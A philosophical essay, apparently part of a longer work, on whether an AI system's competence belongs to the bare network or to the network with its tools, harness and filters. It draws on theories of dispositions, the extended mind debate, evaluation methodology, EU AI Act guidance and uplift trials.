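Barack and Jaegle support the claim that intelligence is a disposition by checking it against McKitrick's four marks of a disposition. They also compare it with two alternatives, that intelligence is a mechanism and that it is a capacity with a high standard of success. If it were a mechanism, people whose brains worked differently would have different intelligences, even if they did equally well at everything. With a high standard of success, someone who makes bad pancakes would not count as able to make pancakes, whereas intelligence covers everything from dismal performance to the best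 possible. There is still a minimum, since a rock doesn't play tennis at all, even badly. Someone who agrees with Chomsky would reject this first step, because Chomsky takes a competence to be whatever lies behind a person's successes.

The claim about changing contexts is easier to accept. Barack and Jaegle imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease who wants to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to a museum. He takes wrong turns, but the street grid limits how lost he can get, and he eventually arrives. With a notebook of directions, he does much better. In the woods, after losing his phone, he can only wander at random. His memory is equally poor in all three cases. Barack and Jaegle add that researchers long underestimated animals because laboratories lacked the cues animals rely on in the wild.

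They then reach their conclusion with a test based on finks. They use "fink" broadly, for anything that prevents a system from responding, including an absence, such as a lack of oxygen for someone disposed to stay awake after coffee. An "autofink" would be a system that prevents its own disposition from manifesting, and they argue that no such system is possible. If a system, just as it is, would not respond when triggered, then either it lacks the disposition or we have picked out the wrong system.

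Barack and Jaegle illustrate this with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together are disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in. No one or two of these parts can do this without the rest, so the disposition belongs to all three together. They say that every agent alone is like the battery, because it would fail at its tasks without the necessary parts of its context.

The test assumes that a thing with a disposition would respond if triggered. Martin's examples seemed to refute that assumption. Barack and Jaegle answer that real wires do not behave like the ones Martin describes, but Lewis's example of the circuit breaker makes this a weak answer.

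What bears the disposition, however, depends mostly on how one describes the trigger. Barack and Jaegle say that the battery alone is disposed to produce a current through any wire attached to it. This disposition is the battery's own, even though the battery cannot manifest it without a wire, because the wire is part of the trigger. They also treat the bulb as part of the trigger, even though the system needs it just as much as it needs the socket. By the same reasoning, the man could be disposed to find his way *if he is in a city with a regular grid*, and this disposition would be his own. Lewis treated the packed vase this way. Barack and Jaegle say that "A is intelligent" is short for "A-in-X is intelligent", where X is the context that suits A. But it could equally be short for "A is disposed to do well in X", which leaves A as the bearer.

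### Fragile glasses and plants

A glass breaks if it falls on a stone floor but not if it falls on a cushion, yet nobody concludes that the fragility belongs to the glass and the floor together. Barack and Jaegle themselves accept, in a footnote, that a glass packed in fluff is still fragile. So we cannot attribute a disposition to a larger system rather than to the object just because it shows itself only in some contexts.

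Barack and Jaegle could reply that a glass breaks under a vast range of blows, whereas agents succeed only in contexts that suit them. This is often true, but Ben, who multiplies in his head, can do it in the woods or on a boat, provided that someone asks him in words he understands. He resembles the glass in this respect, and Ana with her calculator resembles the man with the notebook. If the range of contexts is what matters, some competences belong to agents alone and others do not, which is a more modest conclusion than Barack and Jaegle's.

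Barack and Jaegle discuss a similar objection about plants. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. They call this problem "profound". Their test can find everything a disposition needs to manifest, but it cannot distinguish the bearer's parts from things the bearer merely depends on.

They therefore add what they call the specificity condition. Something in the context is part of the bearer only if the agent needs it for this type of task and not for tasks in general. People need oxygen to navigate, to play tennis and to do mathematics, so oxygen is not part of the bearer, but a notebook of directions can be. The agent is also present in every task, but Barack and Jaegle exempt it from the condition by presupposing it. They think the two tests handle the central cases, but they do not claim that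 the tests are necessary or sufficient.

The condition does not clearly solve even the plant problem. A plant can turn towards the light or draw up water for a while without carbon dioxide, so it seems to need the gas for only a few of its activities, including producing oxygen. The condition would then apparently make the carbon dioxide part of the bearer after all.

It also implies, oddly, that the more an AI system relies on an aid across its work, the less the aid would count as part of the bearer. A code interpreter that a model uses for arithmetic but not for writing letters would be part of the bearer. A harness that manages every task would not be, and neither would a memory file that the harness loads into every prompt.

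### Comparing agents in different contexts

Barack and Jaegle conclude from their view that a mathematics exam with a calculator and the same exam without one are different tasks, because they call on different cognitive operations. Ana would pass one exam and fail the other, but she would not gain or lose an ability between them. This describes her situation well, but it leaves open whether she can multiply.

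They also hold that one cannot strictly compare the intelligence of agents in different contexts. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who lives in the year 3000 and makes tool parts by pressing buttons in an automated factory. George's tools are far better than Fred's, and George would do better on a modern aptitude test, but Fred would do better on a test of the skills rewarded in his own world. On their view, asking which of them is more intelligent makes no sense without first choosing a task and a context.

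Barack and Jaegle still allow comparisons between AI models when researchers give every model the same tasks in the same setting. The results then apply to those tasks in that setting, and claims about other settings need further evidence. They also conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense, which follows only if "general" means success in every context. They accept that a qualified notion of generality would make sense, so their argument sets no limit on how many useful tasks a system could learn.

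If any change of context produced a new agent-in-context, the man with his notebook would be one bearer in the morning and another in the evening. Barack and Jaegle reply with an analogy to the equation of a line, y = mx + b. Changing x moves to another point on the same line, while changing m or b gives a different line. Likewise, some changes leave the agent-in-context the same and others replace it. They do not say which changes replace it, so we cannot use the analogy to decide whether rewording a system prompt creates a new bearer.

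### Otto's notebook and the parity principle

Barack and Jaegle adapted the man in Manhattan from an example in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argued that the mind can extend beyond the skull.

Part of Clark and Chalmers's evidence comes from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to choose the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work would seem to be part of her thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently.

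They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of the cognitive process if it does a job we would readily call cognitive inside the head. One of their examples is long multiplication with pen and paper.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known case concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and also goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

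Clark and Chalmers add a twin who is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards, but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The two would walk to different places, and Clark and Chalmers say the two have different beliefs. By the duplication test, then, Otto's belief is extrinsic to his body. It may still be intrinsic to the system of Otto and his notebook, much as the disposition to give correct products is intrinsic to the system of Ana and her calculator.

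Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with the objection that real mental abilities are portable, while a notebook or a pocket calculator comes and goes. But they think the important thing is that the aid is reliably there when needed, and that brains are not perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk. As Gertler describes it, this implies that a calculator someone keeps clipped to her at all times and uses consistently may be part of her cognitive processing system. If Ana wore her calculator like this, she and the calculator might form one system that can multiply.

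### Code interpreters, search tools and memory files

Clark and Chalmers identify three features that make Otto's notebook a good case: he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically trusts what he reads. A possible fourth is that he consciously accepted the information earlier, but they doubt whether belief requires this. The table applies the first three features to common parts of a scaffolded system.

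| Aid | Is it always there and regularly used? | Is it easy to access? | Does the system trust it automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Only if the harness always provides it and the model rarely does sums without it | Yes, if the model can write the program | Usually, though the program may contain a mistake |
| Search tool | Often not, since a model can answer many questions without searching | Less so, since the model must choose a query and sort through the results | It should not, since strangers wrote the pages |
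| Memory file | Yes, if the harness loads it in every session | Yes, since the text is already in the prompt | Yes, if only the agent adds to it |

The memory file passes, at least in a case like the household assistant that keeps a note about a guest's allergy. It is even easier to use than Otto's notebook, because the assistant does not have to look anything up. A very long file might do worse if the harness copied only a few entries into each prompt, since the note about peanuts might be missing when the man asked for a recipe. Clark and Chalmers say they would hesitate to credit someone with a belief if she struggled to retrieve it and often failed.

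The search tool fails Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting as part of the mind. They expected the internet to fail them too, except for people who are unusually dependent on it and trusting of it.

The interpreter meets the conditions in some products but not in others. It also fits them awkwardly, because they concern stored information and an interpreter does calculations. The parity principle suits it better. If a network multiplied two numbers by a long internal calculation, we would count that calculation as part of its processing, so we should count the interpreter's calculation too. But the principle alone would also count a calculator that Ana borrowed once for ten seconds, so the condition about reliable availability is still needed.

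These verdicts apply to a deployed agent and not to the bare model, since other products may run the same network without the file.

The requirement of constant use also conflicts with Barack and Jaegle's specificity condition, which would exclude an aid that someone needed for every kind of task. Otto uses his notebook for almost everything, and Clark and Chalmers take this as a reason to count it as part of him. Constant use seems the better guide, because it explains why we would hesitate to count a borrowed calculator as part of the person using it.

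### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician". They accuse defenders of the extended mind of a coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring from an object's close interaction with a mind that it is part of that mind. Nerve cells make muscles contract, for example, but are not part of the muscles.

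Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the two sides had largely misunderstood each other. In a passage that the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) quotes, he says that it is almost unintelligible to call a part taken alone "cognitive", and that this is as true of a neuron as of a pencil. The relevant question is whether the pencil is part of something that thinks.

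This answers the joke but not the accusation, because Clark still needs a reason to count the pencil as a part. Adams and Aizawa say that if a person always carried a rock, used it a lot and trusted it completely, Clark's view would make the rock part of her memory. Clark can reply, using the parity principle, that a notebook stores and returns addresses, as memory does, and an ordinary rock does not. His case for the notebook therefore rests on what it does as well as on how closely Otto is connected to it.

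Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They think the argument doesn't settle when thinking spreads across a connected system, and they propose that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its "semantic activity", roughly its use of meaningful symbols. A scaffolded system that copies out whatever its interpreter returns hardly does this. It would come closer if it predicted a ten-digit product, received 75,277 and ran the program again.

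Adams and Aizawa propose a different criterion, which they call a mark of the cognitive, on which a cognitive process must involve content that does not derive from convention. A white flag means surrender only because people agreed that it would. Thoughts do not get their meaning this way, since people cannot decide by agreement what a set of someone's neurons will stand for. The words in Otto's notebook and the digits on a calculator do have conventional meanings, so by this criterion they do not count as cognitive.

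It is unclear whether a language model would meet this criterion. Tokens have conventional meanings, but the network's internal activity may not. No one decided which patterns in Othello-GPT would stand for a black square, yet they seem to track the board. If this counts as the kind of content the criterion requires, the network could qualify even though the interpreter does not. If it doesn't count, the criterion excludes both and doesn't support the view that competence belongs to the model alone.

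Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information differently from tools. They say that none of the tools they list, which include personal computers, can process language as a brain can. Language models running on computers have made that example out of date. The general argument might still hold in another form, since an interpreter follows a program exactly, while a network doing arithmetic seems to combine many narrow rules. But the parts of a single system can work on different principles, as an eye and a memory do. Clark suggests that a general theory of how systems store, transform and retrieve information might cover both brains and notebooks. Adams and Aizawa reply that the possibility of such a theory is not evidence for it, which seems fair.

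For people, the skull is a boundary that both sides can identify, even if they disagree about how much it matters. An AI system has no equivalent boundary, since a network and its interpreter may run on the same machine.

### How far the system extends

Critics also worry that the extended system has no limit. If the interpreter is part of it, perhaps so are the programming language, the people who maintain the language, and the power station that supplies the computer. The user might be included too, since she supplies the question and may correct the answers. A programmer who guides a coding agent through ten failed attempts would then share in its competence. Barack and Jaegle could accept this, because they count other agents as part of an agent's context.

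Clark and Chalmers rely on their conditions to stop the spread. The person who maintains a programming language is not easily accessible to a model running a program, and the model does not consult her. However, they accept that a husband might store some of his beliefs in his wife's memory, and that a regular customer might store beliefs about his favourite meals in a waiter's. They say that cases between these and the internet may have no definite answer, or that the answer may depend on the context in which someone asks.

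Barack and Jaegle look for the smallest system that has the disposition, which excludes anything that makes no difference to it. This works for the battery, the wire and the socket, but it works less well when one part can replace another. Suppose a model can use either a calculator or a code interpreter to multiply large numbers. Removing either one alone would not stop the model from succeeding, so neither is necessary. The network with the calculator and the network with the interpreter both count as smallest systems, and the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

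A vague boundary is not a decisive problem by itself, since we can say that the town hall is in the town even though the town's boundary is vague. But the two approaches can also disagree about clear cases such as the memory file, so someone who wants to know which system has a competence has to choose between them first.

### When success with an aid is to the agent's credit

Epistemologists have a related debate about credit for true beliefs. In *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, Wheeler describes a prominent view on which a person knows something only if she earns a kind of credit by using her cognitive abilities correctly to reach a true belief. Philosophers who hold this view usually assume that these abilities are inside her head. The Sabinus of the title was a rich Roman who bought slaves trained to know Homer and other poets by heart,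 and who thought he knew whatever they knew. Seneca, who tells the story, found this ridiculous.

Pritchard (2010), in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, takes a middle position, arguing that the view that knowledge depends on cognitive ability is compatible with cognitive processes that extend beyond the skin. A person can deserve credit for succeeding with an aid if she has integrated it into her own ways of thinking. Sabinus had not done this with his slaves, since he only repeated lines they fed him.

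Having an aid close by is not enough for integration. Suppose Ana learns to round numbers before she uses her calculator. She would expect 48,213 × 27,064 to be about 1.3 billion, so she would now notice a wrong answer such as 75,277. The calculator is no closer to her than before, but she now contributes more to her correct answers.

This is compatible with Clark and Chalmers's condition that a person trusts the aid automatically, if that trust is only a default. People trust their eyesight without checking it, but a swimmer who sees a stick that looks bent in the water doesn't conclude that it is bent.

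Ernest Sosa divides a complete competence into a seat, a shape and a situation. For a driver, the seat is the skill she keeps even when asleep. The shape is her current condition, such as being awake and sober. The situation includes a dry road and enough light. On an icy road, she still has the skill but lacks the complete competence to drive safely.

For a language model, the seat would presumably be in the parameters. Someone who thinks that competence belongs to the model alone will treat the interpreter as part of the situation, like the dry road. But the interpreter, like Ana's calculator, may make up for a skill the model lacks. Defenders of the extended view can count the interpreter as part of the seat, so that the competence belongs to the larger system. Pritchard's idea suggests that they should do so only when the interpreter is well integrated with the rest of that system.

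AI systems can differ widely in this respect. In one design, the harness recognises every multiplication problem and sends it straight to the interpreter, so the network plays no part in finding the product. The network then deserves no more credit than George would for tools his factory makes while he isn't paying attention. In a second design, the network writes the program but copies out whatever result it gets. In a third, the network decides when a calculation is hard enough to need the interpreter, estimates the answer beforehand and investigates when the two disagree. The network in the third design is the only one that works much like Ana after she has learned to round.

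Some philosophers go further and argue that we should accept extended cognition because it gives people proper credit for what they do with aids. *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (2023) calls this argument flawed. One reason to doubt it is that we can credit someone for using a tool well without counting the tool as part of her, as when we praise a surgeon's skill with a scalpel.

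But Pritchard's account is about knowledge, not the ability to multiply. The network in the third design may deserve credit for getting the right answer and for knowing that it is right, even though the interpreter did the arithmetic.

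## The view that the bearer of a competence must be chosen for the purpose

On a third view, the right bearer of a competence depends on what someone wants to find out. The network and the full product each have competences, and a claim about what "the AI" can do is incomplete until someone says which one it is about. A school choosing a maths tutor and a researcher studying what networks learn from text need to test different systems, and it would be odd to insist that only one of them is asking about the AI's real competence. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, as part of a proposal for measuring AI systems more scientifically.

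### Measuring a capability as a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities as dispositions, which they define as stable, intrinsic features of a system. A system with a strong capability for multiplication would probably give the right products if someone asked for them, even if nobody ever does. They write this as a probability:

> p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, such as giving the correct product, π stands for the features of the context that affect the behaviour, such as how many digits the numbers have, and θ stands for the relevant properties of the system. To measure the capability, researchers keep the system the same, vary the context and record how often the behaviour occurs. They do not need to know how the system works inside.

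For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. Suppose a network gets 98% of two-digit products right, 60% of three-digit ones and 3% of five-digit ones. The measurement is that pattern of scores, since an average would depend on the mix of questions. The average would be 54% on a test with equal numbers of each kind, but 91% on a test with 90% two-digit products and 5% of each other kind. Voudouris and colleagues compare taking such an average to dipping eight makeshift heat detectors, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand, into a cup of tea and concluding that the tea has a temperature of 62.5% because five of them reacted.

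They also criticise a more sophisticated method, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question together. Its simplest version uses this formula, in which θ is now a single number for ability and b is the difficulty of the question:

> probability of success = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

A system whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Researchers usually infer both ability and difficulty only from which systems answered which questions correctly, so adding stronger systems to the comparison can change the estimated ability of a system that has not changed. In this respect the estimate is like a person's rank in height, which drops when taller people enter the room. Voudouris and colleagues accept the method if the difficulties come from an independent theory of what makes the questions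 hard.

Capabilities depend on how demanding a task is. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish them from propensities, which depend on incentives, such as whether a user offers a moral justification for a harmful request. A system may be capable of writing malware but have little propensity to do so.

On this account, researchers can compare two systems without testing them in identical contexts, as they can compare two glasses by the force it takes to break each one. But Barack and Jaegle deny that we can strictly compare the intelligence of agents in different contexts.

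### The glass in the box

Before measuring anything, researchers have to decide what the system is. Voudouris and colleagues list four things that "model" can refer to:

- The bare function with its parameters.
- The function as a company runs it, with a system prompt, a sampling procedure and safety filters.
- The model together with the users who interact with it.
- The full product, including content filters, search tools and fact-checking software.

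These are different systems with different dispositions, and Voudouris and colleagues hold that no one system is always the right one to measure. They complain that a single test score often mixes several systems, so nobody can tell which system's disposition it reflects.

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate this view with a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the glass and the box together are harder to break. Someone who drops the box and finds the glass intact has learned something about the pair, and would be wrong to conclude that the glass is sturdy. Earlier disputes about packed glasses concerned whether the packing removes the glass's disposition to break when struck. Voudouris and colleagues instead describe two bearers, the glass alone and the glass with its box, each with its own disposition.

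Both measurements are useful. Suppose the glass breaks when it falls half a metre on its own, or five metres in its box. A delivery company needs the five-metre figure, while the customer who will unpack the glass needs the half-metre one. Comparing the two shows how much the box contributes. Strong shaking might still break the glass inside the box, and someone who understood what makes the glass breakable could anticipate this. For similar reasons, Voudouris and colleagues recommend that every evaluation focus on the system people use, but they add that safety evaluations may need to examine the bare model more thoroughly.

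Voudouris and colleagues call dispositions intrinsic, but this does not commit them to the view that competence belongs to the model alone. If a network multiplies well only with a calculator, the disposition to give correct products is intrinsic to the pair, as it is for Ana and her calculator. The researchers can measure the network and calculator together without deciding whether the network also has an extrinsic disposition of its own.

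They mention the availability of tools as a contextual feature that researchers might vary. In their formula, a calculator could therefore count as part of the context π or as part of the system that θ describes. If the network gives correct five-digit products 99% of the time with the calculator, the figure is 99% either way. But researchers who count the calculator as context would naturally compare the same network with and without it, while those who count it as part of the system would compare the whole product with rival products.

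### The fixed-point rule

Harding and Sharadin offer a general rule for deciding where a model ends, which they call the fixed-point perspective. It makes sense to treat a part of the scaffolding as belonging to the model if it stays the same in every evaluation of that model, and as belonging to the background conditions if researchers vary it. This rule supports their decision to define abilities for the bare network, since researchers sometimes vary everything around it.

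The rule can give surprising results. Harding and Sharadin describe HELM, a framework for evaluating language models that deliberately prompts different models in the same style. If HELM's tests were the only ones, that style would apparently count as part of each model, although HELM's creators think of prompts as the behaviour of users.

The rule is more sensible if it covers only the tests in a single investigation with a stated purpose. If it covered every test that anyone has ever run, one researcher who tried a new tokenizer would change the boundary of the model for everybody else. The narrower reading fits Harding and Sharadin's remark that the best boundary is the one most useful for the aims of model evaluation.

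### Two evaluators and one network

Suppose a company wants to offer its customers a chatbot with a content filter that never fails. Ella must decide whether the chatbot is safe to release. Farid advises the developer on what could happen if someone stole the network's parameters. Both ask whether "the AI" can write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing their passwords, and both try a thousand requests in each set-up they test.

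| | Ella | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The network and the filter | The network |
| What varies | The wording of the requests | The wording, and whether the filter is on |
| Phishing emails produced | None | None with the filter, 800 without it |
| Verdict | The chatbot cannot write phishing emails | The network can write phishing emails |

Under the fixed-point rule, the filter is part of what Ella is testing, but part of the background in Farid's tests. Their verdicts seem to conflict only if both call what they are testing "the AI". Ella can accept that the network would write the emails without its filter, and Farid can accept that customers will never receive them. They would disagree only if Ella also claimed, wrongly, that the stolen network would be harmless.

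The rule works less neatly for an aid than for an obstacle. Suppose the same network gets 3% of five-digit products right alone and 99% with a calculator. If Ella always keeps the calculator on, it is part of her system, and she can say that the chatbot multiplies well. If Farid switches it on and off, it becomes a background condition, and Harding and Sharadin's definition again seems to credit the bare network with multiplying. So Farid can use the rule to decide where the network ends, but not whether a tool outside it may do the multiplying. He could avoid crediting the bare network by reporting both success rates, as he would under Voudouris and colleagues' method.

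### Whether competence becomes a matter of convention

A critic might say that Ella has made the AI harmless by definition, by choosing to count the filter as part of it. More generally, competence itself looks like a matter of convention if people can choose its bearer. Harding and Sharadin do describe the boundary of a model as largely conventional.

But a conventional boundary does not make the facts inside it conventional. The historic City of London has fewer than 10,000 residents, while Greater London has nearly nine million. Someone who asks for the population of London has to choose between them, but the choice doesn't affect how many people live in either. Similarly, Ella chose to test the chatbot with its filter, but if the filter had let 40 emails through, she could not have reduced that number by describing the system differently.

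We also partly choose how often a system must succeed before we say that it "can" do something, although our choice doesn't change how often it succeeds. Harding and Sharadin normally require reliable success, but they note that a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, may be a concern even if a model exercises it in only one situation. A network that wrote two working phishing emails in a thousand attempts might worry Farid, but nobody would buy a maths tutor with that success rate.

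The freedom to choose the bearer leaves room for misleading claims. A company could advertise its product's score with tools and then, when someone asks about safety, describe only what the product does with its filters on. Both statements could be true, but a reader might assume they are about the same system. This is a reason to follow Voudouris and colleagues in requiring every evaluator to state which system they evaluated.

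Some choices are also much less useful than others. One could define a system as a network plus a list of answers to tomorrow's exam. This system would pass tomorrow, but nobody could use that fact to predict its results the day after. The value of a narrow choice depends on how stable the surroundings are. Harding and Sharadin imagine that an auctioneer employs Kevin to spot forged Ming vases, although Kevin has only memorised which vases are genuine. This works as long as he has already seen every vase that arrives.

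The view is less convincing when the answer should not depend on anyone's purpose. If frustrating a desire harms whoever has it, as in a view that Goldstein and Levinstein mention, an evaluator's purpose can't determine who is harmed. Voudouris and colleagues could fairly reply that they are measuring capabilities and propensities, not identifying beings with interests. But then choosing a bearer for a test of competence would not settle which system, if any, has a mind.

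### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. According to its recitals, a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not itself a system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, regardless of how its developer puts it on the market. The Act therefore attributes competence to the model, while treating the system as something different.

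Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. That figure describes the network's training and does not depend on its tools. But the Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the relevant guidance warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested exploring thresholds based on capabilities. Anyone setting such a threshold would have to decide which tools a model may use in the test.

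The guidance is a code of practice that independent experts prepared. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as voluntary, and the Commission has confirmed that following it is an adequate way for providers to show compliance with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission to begin a year later.

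The code's safety chapter, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Under the chapter, though, providers should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when the model runs. The duties therefore concern the model, but providers can't assess its risks by examining the network alone.

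### Testing with tools

Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework that explains how they will assess and reduce serious risks. The framework must identify the points at which the company will run additional, simpler tests. These points may depend on changes in who can use the model, how much computing power it has when it runs, or its "affordances", which would include its access to tools. A company might therefore need to retest a network after connecting it to a code interpreter, even though the network's parameters had not changed.

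An appendix to the chapter covers how hard testers should try to bring out a model's capabilities. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the tests must use up-to-date methods that reduce the chance of underestimating the model, and must match both its expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. Suitable measures include giving the model tools, scaffolding, better prompts or more computing time.

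Evaluators who follow the requirement to match likely misusers are choosing a bearer for a purpose. If criminals could plausibly connect a network to a code interpreter, the risk depends on the network with an interpreter, whether or not the developer's own product includes one. Testing only the bare network could then underestimate the danger, and so could testing only the finished product, whose filters might hide what a stolen copy of the network could do.

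The list of measures also includes finetuning, which on Harding and Sharadin's account creates a new model. Whether the model is new hardly matters to a regulator, because if someone could cheaply finetune the network for misuse, the finetuned version is part of the risk of releasing the original.

The same Future of Life Institute page compares what eight developers reported about their tests in late 2025. At least one varied its limits on how much text a model could produce in hacking tests, and at least one reported results based on five attempts at each question in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on the European Commission's list of signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The other four, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are not on the list.

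Outside evaluators can't always choose what to test, because developers often give them limited access, information and time. Harding and Sharadin point out that users may not see some of the scaffolding, as when a chatbot consults an external search system without showing it. An evaluator who can only type into a finished chatbot is in Ella's position, even if she is asking Farid's question. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms.

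### Whether the law looks too far inside the machine

Some legal scholars argue that courts and the public are too quick to explain what an AI system does by its inner nature. They borrow the term "dispositionism" from psychology, where it means explaining people's behaviour by their character. Its critics say this leads us to overlook the person's situation. Similarly, describing an AI system as acting autonomously can draw attention away from the companies and people who shaped its behaviour. When an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, one headline reported that a self-driving Uber had killed a woman, as though the car were the culprit.

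Courts have disagreed about whether Google publishes the defamatory material that its search engine turns up. Some judges decided that it does not, reasoning that no human takes part in producing the results. In *Trkulja v Google*, an Australian judge held that Google did intend to publish what its automated systems produced, because it had designed them to do so. Part of the disagreement is due to differences between the cases, such as whether anyone had told Google about the material. But the judges also described much the same technology in very different ways.

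A patent dispute shows the risk more clearly. Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. An Australian judge accepted that an AI system could be an inventor, partly because he assumed that DABUS was semi-autonomous and set its own goals. The appeal court overturned the decision and pointed out that the evidence did not support those assumptions.

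Critics of dispositionism recommend looking at everyone who influenced what a system did. For example, an operator who uses a system in conditions that its developer explicitly warned against should bear some of the responsibility. This is sensible advice about liability, but it does not show that AI systems lack dispositions in the philosophical sense. A glass has dispositions but no will or autonomy. Saying that a network is disposed to produce defamatory text does not make the network responsible for the text or excuse the developer, who may be liable because it should have discovered the disposition before release. The part of the argument that relies on chatbots being able only to return text is also out of date, since a harness can now let a model run programs.

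### What people can do with a model

The bearer of a competence can also include a person. Harding and Sharadin leave open how a model's abilities relate to what people can do with it, but neither kind of ability implies the other. A model may be able to write a working program that a beginner doesn't know how to run. A beginner may also finish a task that the model would fail alone, by combining the model's partial answers with common sense.

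This distinction matters for tests of "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves people's performance on a dangerous task. Voudouris and colleagues argue that when people try to hack a computer with an AI system's help, the outcome may depend more on the people than on the AI. Sorting them by skill does not fully control for this, because motivation, personality, team size and knowledge of how to get around a model's safeguards also affect the outcome. It is then unclear whether the result reflects the AI system or the human team.

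Random assignment deals with part of this objection. If researchers choose at random who gets the AI system, motivated and skilled people should be spread fairly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in success is probably due to the AI. The result is still about people like the participants, and trained specialists might gain more or less from the same system.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial of this kind in February 2026, with 153 novices. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out that the models helped somewhat or hindered the participants. The models were from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for later ones.

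The trial measured what novices could do using the models, not what the models could do. The models might have given good advice that the novices could not carry out, or poor advice that nobody could have used. To find out which, researchers would have to assess the advice separately from what the novices did with it.

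## How far measured ability changes when the harness changes

If competence belongs to the model alone, the harness is only part of the setting, so a model that does better than others in one harness should also do better in another. If competence belongs to the model together with its harness, each combination has its own competence, and the best model in one harness might be ordinary in another. Researchers can check whether the ranking holds by running the same models on the same tasks in several harnesses.

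### Two models in two harnesses

The scores in this example are invented. Models A and B attempt the same tasks, first in a simple harness and then in a fuller one.

| | Simple harness | Full harness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Mean | 45% | 65% | 55% |

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, divide such scores into parts:

> score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

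The model effect is a model's mean minus the overall mean, which is −10 points for A and +10 for B. The harness effect is likewise −10 for the simple harness and +10 for the full one. If these were the only effects, B would score 55 + 10 + 10 = 75% in the full harness. It actually scores 80%, and the extra 5 points are the interaction, which measures how well a particular model and harness suit each other. Squaring each effect and summing over the four scores gives 400 for the models, 400 for the harnesses and 100 for the interaction, or about 44%, 44% and 11% of the variation.

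Other invented scores show what each effect looks like by itself.

| Pattern | A, simple | A, full | B, simple | B, full | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model effect only | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% | Competence belongs to the model, since the harness makes no difference |
| Harness effect only | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% | Competence belongs to the system, since only the harness makes a difference |
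| Both effects, no interaction | 30% | 50% | 60% | 80% | Mixed. B leads by 30 points in either harness, but how well each model does depends on the harness |
| Interaction only | 40% | 70% | 70% | 40% | Competence belongs to the system, since neither model is better until one names the harness |

The view that an evaluator must choose the bearer of the competence to suit the purpose is compatible with all four patterns. The choice matters little in the first pattern and a great deal in the last.

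Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose a new harness raises one model's success rate from 50% to 80% and another's from 80% to 94%. The first gains 30 points and the second only 14, which looks like an interaction. But the harness multiplied the odds of success by about four for both models, from 1:1 to 4:1 for the first and from 4:1 to about 16:1 for the second. Several studies below use odds for this reason.

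### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

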